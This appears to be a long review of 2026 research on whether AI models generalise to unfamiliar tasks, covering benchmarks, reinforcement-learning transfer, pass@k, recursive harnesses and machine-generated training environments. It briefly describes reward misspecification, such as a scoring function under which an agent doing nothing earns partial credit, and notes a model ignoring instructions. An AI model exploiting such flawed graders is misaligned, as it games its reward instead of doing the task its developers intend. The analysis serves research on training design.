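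### Problems without a published answer

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right, because the human solutions contained errors. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model can't have memorised the answers, since nobody had published them. But the calculations are well defined, and physics papers and textbooks are full of similar ones, so most are probably new instances of a familiar kind of work.

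The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 go further, since no human had solved those problems. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, and so believed to be infeasible in general. In November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson's later post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This result, an open problem since the late 1970s, means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a quantity closely related to the determinant of a matrix. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, also appeared that month. Faisal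 reports that Levent Alpöge produced it working with Anthropic's model Claude.

These proofs show that AI systems can find solutions when there was no human solution to copy. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can do kinds of work they haven't practised, because proving theorems is one of the most heavily practised tasks. The training text contains a vast number of worked proofs, and mathematics is a standard subject for reinforcement learning because its answers are easy to check. Software such as the proof checker Lean can grade a formal proof exactly, even when nobody knows in advance what a correct proof looks like. Few other kinds of work combine so many worked examples with answers that are this easy to check.

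In practice, too, a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in the other. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, yet it did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though much of that failure came from the set-up. Another example is retrograde chess, where the solver has to deduce which moves led to a given position. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at its "High" reasoning setting on 12 such problems, twice each. The model failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. In one attempt, it ruled out a 45-move sequence because a pawn blocked the bishop's path, although the bishop could have passed before the pawn got there.

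Pricope chose the final problems partly because Astra had failed them, so its 8% success rate on them understates its ability. The original pool is a better guide. Astra attempted 58 problems twice without tools and failed at least once on 47 of them. It solved the other 11 both times, which puts its overall success rate between 19% and 59%. That is still poor compared with 49 out of 50 in physics, given that the rules of chess are simple and Astra knows them. Pricope suspects that the web contains too few worked explanations of retrograde problems. This fits the idea that coverage in the training data matters, but it remains a guess because nobody has measured how many such explanations the data contained.

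The distinction between new solutions and new kinds of task is arguably overdrawn. A famous problem stays open because the known methods have failed on it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. If she is right, the system reached something like the fourth grade of novelty, a new concept, which is arguably harder than learning an unfamiliar game and closer to what research demands. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers also think the proofs and the games draw on the same abilities, such as planning, memory and exploration.

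This objection refutes the claim that models can only rearrange solutions people have already found. It doesn't remove the distinction, because a task can be familiar in kind and still need a new idea, as the Unique Games proof did. A model that invents a construction in mathematics has a large literature to build on and a precise standard for success, and the proof isn't evidence of how it would do without them. The organisers' suggestion that common abilities are involved is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that scores on games and mathematics rose in the same months. OpenAI also used unreleased models for some of its most important mathematical results, so the system behind a proof may not be the one that took the ARC tests.

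New results also don't always involve new ideas. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*). Nobody could have copied the curves, since they were new, but the method was 20 years old. To judge how novel a mathematical result is, someone has to read the proof, as Moshkovitz did.

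### Predicting success from a task's demands

All these tests measure whether a model succeeded on a particular set of tasks. ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in April 2026 by researchers led by the University of Cambridge, is meant to predict success on tasks the model hasn't attempted. It rates every task on 18 scales, including how much attention and reasoning the task requires and how unusual it is (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). Researchers run a model on many rated tasks to find what level of each demand it can handle, then use this profile and a new task's ratings to predict whether the model will succeed.

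Suppose, for example, that a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 and unusual material up to level 3. It should manage a task rated 3 on both, but would probably fail one rated 3 for reasoning and 5 for unusualness. The researchers use the same logic to argue that studies disagree about whether models can reason because the studies set tasks at very different levels.

If such predictions work well, novelty is a matter of degree, and better models can handle more of it. The results on esoteric languages and the ARC games fit this view better than the view that models fail on any task unlike their training data. A developer could also rate a planned type of work and estimate whether the model needs new training tasks before paying experts to write them.

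But "unseen" here means that the prediction method had no result for the task. The task may still closely resemble something in the model's training data, so accurate predictions don't by themselves show that a model generalises widely. The predictions would be least reliable for work that depends on an ability missing from the 18 scales. A profile also applies only to the set-up in which the model was measured. A profile of GPT-5.6 measured without its earlier reasoning would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do with the procedure Zeng and colleagues built around them.

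## Does training on some tasks improve a model at others?

Testing a finished model on unfamiliar tasks shows what it can do, but not which part of its training made that possible. To find out, researchers train copies of one model on different tasks, then test every copy on tasks that none of them were trained on. If training in a few fields improves a model in most others, developers will not need human-made training tasks for many kinds of work.

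### Mathematics, conversation and code

Comparisons of this kind often change the tasks and the grader together, so it is unclear which caused a difference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with the same optimiser and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or ordinary requests to a chatbot. One type of grader compared the final answer with a reference answer, as in RLVR. The other was a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score a whole response without a reference answer.

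| Training prompts | Grader | Mathematics | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Reference answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reference answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

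The scores are percentages on MATH500, on HumanEval (short Python programs) and on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each response with one from an early GPT-4.

Training on chat requests raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics raised the code score by 24 points, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. The exception was chat, where training with an answer-checking grader helped, but the score levelled off in the mid-60s, far below what chat training reached. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same grader on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 65.0, so more prompts of that kind would probably not have closed the gap. A base model twice the size showed the same pattern.

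The base model probably had most of the mathematical and programming skill already. A thousand chat prompts were enough to raise the code score to 83.5, and five thousand did no better. A thousand prompts are very little practice for learning programming, but they may be enough to make a model use what it learned from code during text prediction. Yin and colleagues show that better formatting can't explain the gains, since reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors started at only 1.8%. But training can also improve a model's reasoning by drawing out an ability it already had.

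Chat training also relied on human judgement, but people supplied a large collection of preferences for training a general reward model rather than 5,000 answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have picked up some sense of correctness from those preferences. It also rewards the qualities that the conversation test measures, which gives chat training an advantage on that test, though the ranking stayed the same with a different judge.

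Imitation transferred much worse than reinforcement learning. After training to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, the base model's mathematics score fell from 71.6 to 46.2.

Hu and colleagues (2026) found less transfer in a broader comparison, *Breaking Barriers*. They compared many openly available models with their base models, and also trained their own models on single subjects. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on tasks similar to the training tasks. Gains on other tasks were inconsistent, and could vanish when the tasks required a different pattern of reasoning. Mathematics and short programs are similar by this standard, since both reward careful steps towards one checkable result. Transfer between them is therefore little evidence that a model would also improve at handling expense claims.

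### One simulated company

Office work is a harder test, because the model has to use tools over many steps. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 linked records and 23 tools for searching and changing them. The model does customer support tasks, such as finding orders that a customer placed within 30 days after opening a complaint. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, and a judge model scored each attempt by the share of rubric criteria it met.

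They trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks, going through them once. They then tested it on tasks from the same shop and on four outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 new tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service at another shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Simple (one call to a program) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
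| BFCL Parallel (several calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

Toolathlon is the most interesting of these because its tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts. Mehta and colleagues compared the model's attempts from before and after training and found that it had become better at doing steps in the right order and at applying conditions such as date limits, which are useful skills in almost any office.

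The experiment doesn't show why the training transferred. Mehta and colleagues credit realistic workflows and expert-written rubrics, but they trained only one model in one environment and didn't compare that environment with a cheaper or cruder one. A thousand program-generated tasks might have taught the model the same habits. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, and its buyers would especially want to see that comparison.

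Most of the 108 Toolathlon tasks also remained unsolved after training. Over three runs, the trained model solved 38 tasks at least once, up from 32 before training, and 19 every time, up from 10. The second count measures reliability, while the first comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

### New skills, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR adds skills or only makes existing ones reliable. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. At pass@256, a problem counts as solved even if only one of the 256 attempts is correct.

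Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 1% of the time. After training, it solves half of them 60% of the time and the rest never. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, and the trained model's is ½ × (1 − 0.4ᵏ).

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 8 | 8% | 50% |
| 32 | 28% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but a mathematician with a proof checker might prefer to run the base model 256 times and keep whatever passes. Training can reduce the number of problems a model solves over many attempts because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one. Making one successful method more likely therefore makes other methods rarer, including some that would have solved other problems.

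Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues found this crossover in real models (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, 2025). In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RLVR-trained models solved more problems than base models with only a few attempts, but fewer with many. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, whereas imitating a stronger model can teach it new ones.

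When *k* is very large, a base model can score well by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer at least once on about 64% of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found that some of the solutions were valid.

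In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argued that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at high *k* did not improve, which fits Yue and colleagues' findings.

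Results from 2026 don't settle the dispute for every kind of task. The models that Yin and colleagues trained beat their base model on AIME problems at every *k* up to 32, but the base model might still overtake them with more attempts, as it does after 69 in the invented example. The K2 Team's office-work model and the robot-sorting puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* are better evidence of new ability, because training brought success on tasks that had gone unsolved in at least 32 attempts. The claim that RLVR never adds anything is no longer tenable. But these successes came from training designed to go beyond what the model could already do, and ordinary RLVR on familiar mathematics may still do little more than improve reliability.

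Reliability and new ability are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so even its pass@256 is under 1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time. The model can now do a task that was practically impossible before, without having learned any new kind of step. This matters for research and engineering, where much of the work consists of long tasks with few unfamiliar steps.

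### Combining learned skills

The calculation depends on a model being able to combine its skills. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* tested this with artificial functions that transform strings of letters, so that no solution could come from the web. As an invented example, *f* might reverse a string and *g* might double each letter. The model first learns each function separately, turning "cat" into "tac" with *f* and into "ccaatt" with *g*. Reinforcement learning then taught models to work out combinations they hadn't seen, such as *g*(*f*(cat)) = "ttaacc". The ability extended to longer chains of functions than any in the training problems. It also carried over to a different task where the model hadn't practised combining skills, provided it had already learned that task's basic skills.

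If this holds widely, people would have to supply training material for the basic skills of each field but not for every combination of them. But *OMEGA* found only limited gains on problems that combined separately practised skills. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write small programs from a fixed set of basic operations. The models learned to combine operations by imitating demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. A handful of demonstrations was enough if the problems couldn't be solved by a shortcut, but ten times as many failed to teach the skill if they could. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't teach the models to build deeper combinations.

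*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion using models trained to find the shortest routes on maps. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on longer routes. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend this limit, which depended on what the training data covered.

The choice of training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do when the problems are just beyond its current ability, so an experiment whose problems require new combinations can succeed where another fails. What the models learned beforehand also matters, and no experiment has varied both factors across all of these tasks.

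### Splitting a problem into familiar pieces

In a July 2026 blog post, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT instead proposed leaving much of the combining to the harness, the software around a model that controls what text it sees and which tools it can use. Most agent harnesses add the result of every step to one growing text, which the model rereads before its next step. After hundreds of steps, that text may be unlike anything in the training data. Their alternative, the Recursive Language Model, keeps long material outside the model's view. The model writes a program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a new model call, and combines the answers.

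To count the complaints among 1,000 emails, a program might split them into 20 batches of 50, call a model to count the complaints in each batch, and add up the results. With 8,000 emails, it would make 160 calls of the same length. To count spoilers in film reviews instead, it would only need to change the instruction for each batch, so every call would still be similar to ones the model has handled before, even though the whole task may be new.

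Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested the idea on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. They trained it on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the model had to give statistics about the types of question in a long list, which was 32,000 tokens long in training and 256,000 in the test. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose almost in step with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones.

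Learning also carried over to new subjects. Training on lists of questions made the model better at detecting spam, and training to find texts in a similar writing style helped it find mathematically similar problems. When ordinary code could solve the whole task, a simpler harness that let the model write programs often worked well too. The recursive harness had a clear advantage when each piece of the task required judgement.

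*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why isolating the pieces helps. Training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, which may not be the rule its designers intended. If nested arithmetic problems always end in "add 0" during training, for example, the result of the previous step always equals the final answer, so a model given all the working can learn to copy it. Copying works on new problems that also end in "add 0" but fails when the last step is "add 1". A model given only the current step has no earlier result to copy. Yang and colleagues prove that isolation makes little difference on problems like those in training, but in their experiments the model given all the working broke down on problems only modestly longer than those in training.

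In *Reasoning Cache*, a model repeatedly summarises its work and continues from the summary. After training on short stretches of reasoning, it can reason for about ten times as long.

The gains were smaller when the test tasks did not break into parts the same way as the training tasks. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. The weaker model gained seven points to reach 22.3, slightly below the 22.6 it had scored without the harness or the training.

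Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, work out how to split that benchmark's tasks, and build artificial tasks that split the same way. Training the stronger model to imitate successful solutions to these tasks raised its average to 58.5. Claude wrote the practice tasks, but people had told it which benchmarks to prepare for and supplied examples of them, so this falls well short of learning a kind of work that no one foresaw.

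Models need to learn how to split up tasks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues chained together four tasks, each of which the trained model solved 97.5% of the time when given separately. If the tasks didn't interfere with each other, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55%. Advising it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself reduced this to 47%, while training it to do so raised it to 77.5%.

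A strategy could also carry over to a task where it is wrong. For example, a model that learned to count complaints by adding up batch totals might count the people who wrote them the same way, and so count anyone who appears in two batches twice. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, looked for this error and found it no more often in a model trained with the recursive harness than in the untrained one. Harmful transfer remains a reasonable worry, and nobody has measured it well. Hurley's study had only 13 pairs of tasks, and one of its accuracy measures changed greatly when Hurley reran it with a different random seed.

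### What theory can guarantee

Experiments can only sample the tasks that a model might meet. A mathematical guarantee would be worth more, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved one that says something useful about models with billions of parameters. For scores between 0 and 1, it has this form:

expected score on new tasks ≥ average score in training − (1 + 1/√*n*) × √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*]

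Here *m* is the number of training tasks, *n* is the number of attempts sampled for each, and *C* is the compressed size, in bits, of the change that training made to the model. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The intuition is that a small change can't store the answers to thousands of problems, so a high score must come from something more general.

With 10,000 training tasks, 16 attempts at each and 95% confidence, the subtracted term is about 0.08 if the change fits into 100 bits. A model that averages 80% in training will then average at least 72% on new tasks. If the change takes a million bits, the subtracted term is more than 7, so the guaranteed minimum score is negative and therefore useless.

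Zhu and colleagues therefore had to make the change extremely small. They trained a model normally, taught a second copy to reproduce its behaviour by adjusting very few numbers, and then rounded those numbers. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the original performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the compressed models' actual scores.

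This rules out pure memorisation as an explanation for their scores. However, the "new tasks" here are drawn from the same source as the training tasks, which is the mildest grade of novelty. No theorem could cover arbitrary new kinds of task without assuming something about how they relate to the old ones, because the same problem may have different right answers in each, as it does in ordinary addition and addition in base 9.

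Zhu and colleagues also give a version for tasks from a different source, but it requires a graded sample of those tasks. With 1,000 graded tasks, the model's true average is at most about four points below its measured average, at 95% confidence. An ordinary exam gives the same assurance, and both require someone to write the tasks first.

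## Can machines write the tasks and the tests?

A practice environment is mostly software, and language models now write software well. In 2026 several research groups had models write collections of practice applications, along with the tasks and the code that grades attempts at them. If training on these collections worked as well as training on purchased ones, developers could prepare a model for a new kind of office work without hiring anyone who does that work.

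### From a topic to a graded task

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called Agent World Model. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 writes 1,000 working applications and ten tasks for each.

GPT-5 first generates ideas for applications similar to the 100 examples. A filter removes those that only display content, such as news sites, because the tasks have to change stored records. It also removes near-duplicates and limits the number from common types, such as online shops. The remaining ideas include software for a veterinary practice and a scheduler for volunteers' shifts.

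GPT-5 writes the tasks before any of the software exists. Suppose one task is to cancel an order in an online shop. The application then needs a table of orders with a status column, a sample order that can still be cancelled, and a tool for cancelling it. GPT-5 designs the database, fills it with sample records, specifies the tools and writes the program behind them. On average, the program has about 2,000 lines and 35 tools. Finally, GPT-5 writes code that checks each attempt by comparing the database before and after it. In the example, this code would check that the right order's status had changed to "cancelled".

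If a component crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and can try up to five times to fix it. More than 85% of components ran the first time. The process costs less than a dollar per application, while laboratories pay about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website.

These checks show that the software runs, but not that it works correctly. The pipeline even accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables have failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each inspected 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible. Many of the bugs were minor, such as a tool that mishandles an empty input, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error.

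### Wrong tests and impossible tasks

Machine-written checking code can wrongly fail an agent, but it can also catch errors that the record of the agent's actions doesn't show. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. Code that expected a change would have failed the agent, although the record showed that it had succeeded. In another case, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later tool call worked, so the record looked like a success, but the checking code found that the real event hadn't changed.

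Wang and colleagues therefore give both kinds of evidence to a judge model, which makes the final decision. They also trained models with each kind of grader alone, and tested them on τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark:

| Grader used in training | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.8% | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| Judge model alone | 15.7% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Checking code alone | 14.9% | 29.6% | 29.5% |
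| Judge model with checking code | 22.6% | 33.5% | 39.0% |

Training with either grader alone mostly failed to improve the model or made it worse. Every row used the same applications and tasks, so a large supply of them helps little without a good grader.

Even the combined grader's accuracy is uncertain. When GPT-5.1 judged the same 100 attempts five times each, its verdict on whether the agent had completed the task changed at least once for 9.2% of them. This measures consistency, so a judge that repeated the same mistakes every time would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts.

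Some faults reward an agent for doing the wrong thing. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, had a model rebuild small phone apps from screenshots and write a scoring function into each one. They illustrate the method with an order for a beef burger without onions:

score = ½ × (1 if the cart contains a burger) + ½ × (1 if the cart contains no onions)

A burger with onions scores 0.5, as intended. But an empty cart contains no onions, so an agent that does nothing also scores 0.5, and an agent that orders only onions scores 0. Training on this function would favour doing nothing over a clumsy attempt. The model also writes a test that carries out the task correctly and confirms that the reward appears, but this test can't expose the fault. The Laguna pipeline's rule that an empty submission must fail would catch it.

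A judge model that looks only at the screen is no more reliable. On 149 rebuilt apps, such a judge passed 71.8% of the best agent's attempts, while the scoring code gave full marks to 49.0%. In one failure the judge missed, the agent booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops.

Agent World Model has a subtler fault of this kind. It penalises an agent that never uses a tool, even though using none is sometimes the right response. The 8B model's score for recognising such cases fell from 76.4% to 70.8% after training, and Wang and colleagues think the penalty is the likely cause.

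Impossible tasks do less damage because the model learns nothing from them, but they waste computing time and make a collection look harder than it is. Wang and colleagues report that their three models never solved 24% to 28% of the tasks during training. They take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but if 11.5% to 14% of tasks can't be completed, roughly half of the unsolved ones may be broken.

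The usual remedy is to keep only tasks that some model has already solved. In a pipeline called Endless Terminals, a leading model must solve each task at least once in 16 attempts, which eliminates about half of the tasks that passed the earlier checks, according to the blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*. This filter also removes tasks that are solvable but too hard for that model, which are the ones a leading laboratory would most want for its next model.

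### Do more environments help?

When Wang and colleagues trained their 4B model on only 10 applications, it became much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it overfit to them. The model improved substantially when trained on 100 applications, and further with 526. They didn't have enough computing power to train on all 1,000.

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,978 environments. Despite the similar name, this is a separate project, from Renmin University and ByteDance. Its agents search the web for real data to fill the databases, so the writing model doesn't have to invent every record. It keeps a tool that passes more than half of its own unit tests, and a task that an agent completes in at least two of five trial runs. As the number of environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score over four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains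 after 500.

That figure probably overstates the effect of adding environments. The score with zero environments matches that of the untrained Qwen3-8B, but *Agent-World*'s training also included imitating 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger ByteDance model, which may account for part of the rise. Half of the total gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%.

Dong and colleagues also use training results to guide the next batch of tasks. A diagnosis agent looks for the environments where the model does worst, and the pipeline writes new tasks for them. One round raised a 14B model's score on database work from 29.5% to 36.3%, and a second raised it to 38.1%. The next section covers systems that also train the task-writer.

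Smaller collections can also be useful. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, generated 191 environments with about 7,000 tasks. One agent called each environment's tools 100 times, sometimes with deliberately invalid requests, while a second checked the results against the code. Environments that behaved correctly less than 85% of the time were discarded. Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B in two steps, first by imitating a larger model's attempts and then by reinforcement learning:

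| Tool-use benchmark | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 28.9% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Tau-Bench | 38.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0% | 71.7% | 72.5% |

Imitation accounted for between about half and nearly all of each gain. In a test that varied the number of environments used for imitation, the first 20 helped a 4B model most. Wang and colleagues saw harm with 10 environments, but their model learned by trial and error, with no good examples to copy.

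### How far from the training tasks were the tests?

Song and colleagues also tested whether their environments helped only because they resembled the benchmark. They ranked the environments by similarity to those in BFCL's multi-turn tasks, then trained one copy of a 4B model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. Both copies improved clearly and by similar amounts. This suggests the model learned general habits of tool use, such as looking up a record before changing it.

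This result is useful but narrow, and comes from one small model, one benchmark and imitation training. Even the least similar environments were databases with a list of tools, the same setup that the benchmark tests. The comparison shows that practice with, say, hotel bookings can help with file management when both use the same kind of interface. It gives little indication of how well the model would do other kinds of work.

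The interface itself may explain some of the published gains. Wang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues tested the same untrained 8B model, and versions of it trained with Agent World Model and EnvScaler, on two of the same benchmarks:

| 8B model | BFCL (Wang) | BFCL (Dong) | τ²-Bench (Wang) | τ²-Bench (Dong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.8% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| Agent World Model | 65.9% | 40.0% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
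| EnvScaler | 36.8% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 37.9% |

The τ²-Bench results agree closely, and both groups found that the two collections help. On BFCL the ranking reverses. The groups used different versions of BFCL, but that probably doesn't fully explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues made every model call tools through the wrapper that Agent World Model uses in training. With the wrapper, training raised the model's score on BFCL's simplest calls from 59.6% to 80.4%. Dong and colleagues measured 90.2% on the corresponding category for the same model before training. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice with the wrapper. On the tasks that needed the most tool calls, training added only 1.1 points.

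Cao and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They trained an agent in rebuilt versions of WeChat mini-apps, then had people judge its performance on 149 new tasks in the real apps. The agent completed 63 tasks, up from 55 before this training, while an agent trained in the real apps completed 61. The two-task difference is too small to show that training in the copies works better, but it is far cheaper. Renting phones to run through 1,000 tasks once in the real apps would cost more than $28,000.

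Dong and colleagues tested furthest from their training tasks, using benchmarks that included software repair, mathematics and general assistant work. On Claw-Eval, a set of realistic assistant tasks, the 8B model's score rose from 25.6% to 30.5%. This 4.9-point gain shows transfer, but it is much smaller than the 40-point gain in web search, and imitation of the stronger model may again have contributed.

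In most of these experiments, a strong model wrote tasks for a weaker one. A leading laboratory has no stronger model to write tasks for its best one. That may matter less than it seems, because writing a task can be easier than doing it. For example, a model that builds a database for a task can record where the answer is. GPT-5.1 completed only 36.1% of the tasks that its predecessor GPT-5 had written for Agent World Model, although some of those tasks were broken and GPT-5.1 sometimes ignored its instructions. Cao and colleagues also found a few apps that a model could build but not operate.

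### New tasks or new environments?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that building more applications prepares an agent for unfamiliar environments, while writing more tasks for one application does not. The paper defines an environment by its rules: which actions are possible, what each one does, what the agent can see and what feedback it gets. A thousand expense claims in one accounting system all follow the same rules, so an agent trained on them could learn that approval always comes after the receipts and never find out that another company does it the other way round. If the rules keep changing during training, no fixed routine works, and the agent has to learn to work out the rules.

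They also propose a measure of how different two environments *E* and *E*′ are:

*d*(*E*, *E*′) = the largest value, over all agents π in a chosen set, of *D*[*P*(*z*₁…*z*_H | π, *E*), *P*(*z*₁…*z*_H | π, *E*′)]

Each *z* is one step of observation, action and feedback, *H* is the number of steps, and *D* measures the distance between two probability distributions. If no agent in the set can tell the two environments apart, the distance is zero and the second environment adds nothing. This is a sensible way to exclude copies that differ only in their code. But renaming every button produces a positive distance, so the measure doesn't show which differences are worth learning from.

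Zhang, Kong and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that a few carefully built environments may be more useful than many generated ones. They agree that experts are often the fastest route to quality, and see generation as an inexpensive way to add controlled variations. They largely concede the second objection, that many agents will only ever work in one system, where more tasks are enough. To the third, that agents may learn the peculiarities of artificial environments, they reply that real systems rarely let researchers change one rule at a time and see what happens.

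The argument is reasonable, but the experiments that varied the number of environments don't test it properly, because each new environment also added new tasks. In Agent World Model, 10 applications contain at most 100 tasks, while the 526 used for training had 3,315. Training on 10 applications may have done harm because there were too few tasks, rather than too few sets of rules. Mehta and colleagues' simulated computer-parts shop is a partial counterexample, because training on 1,000 expert-written tasks in that one environment improved a model on four outside benchmarks. But that model was also about 90 times the size of the 4B model. A fair test would train one copy of a model on 1,000 tasks from one application and another copy on 1,000 tasks spread over 500 applications.

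### Tidier than real work

Generated environments usually have a simulated user who knows what they want and tools that return complete answers. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to both. Some simulated users are vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details, and some tools fail, cut off their output or return wrong information. At most half of the attempts at each task include this noise, and its level rises only once the model does almost as well with it as without it.

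| Qwen3-8B, average pass rate | Retail, tidy | Retail, noisy | Delivery, tidy | Delivery, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.3% | 24.1% | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Trained without noise | 46.5% | 31.8% | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Trained with noise | 47.6% | 36.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |

The model trained without noise still lost almost 15 points in retail under noisy conditions. Training with noise recovered about a third of that loss without lowering scores in noise-free conditions. But adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training and left the delivery scores at 14.8% and 13.3%.

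Machines can therefore supply some of the missing noise, but people chose the categories from which a language model generated it. Several of the researchers also helped build the noisy benchmark, so the noise in training probably has much in common with the noise in testing. A real accounts department has problems that nobody would think to simulate, such as a supplier whose invoices always carry last month's date.

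### What people still supplied

None of these pipelines needed an expert to write individual tests, but all of them relied on people for the following:

- The text behind the base model. GPT-5 can design an order database because programmers have published a great many of them. It would have much less to draw on for work that people do without leaving written records or software.
- The seed topics. Agent World Model began with 100 website names, and EnvScaler with tasks from two existing collections. *Agent-World* used descriptions of real online services, tool manuals and companies' product plans. Cao and colleagues needed the real apps and 969 instructions based on real tasks.
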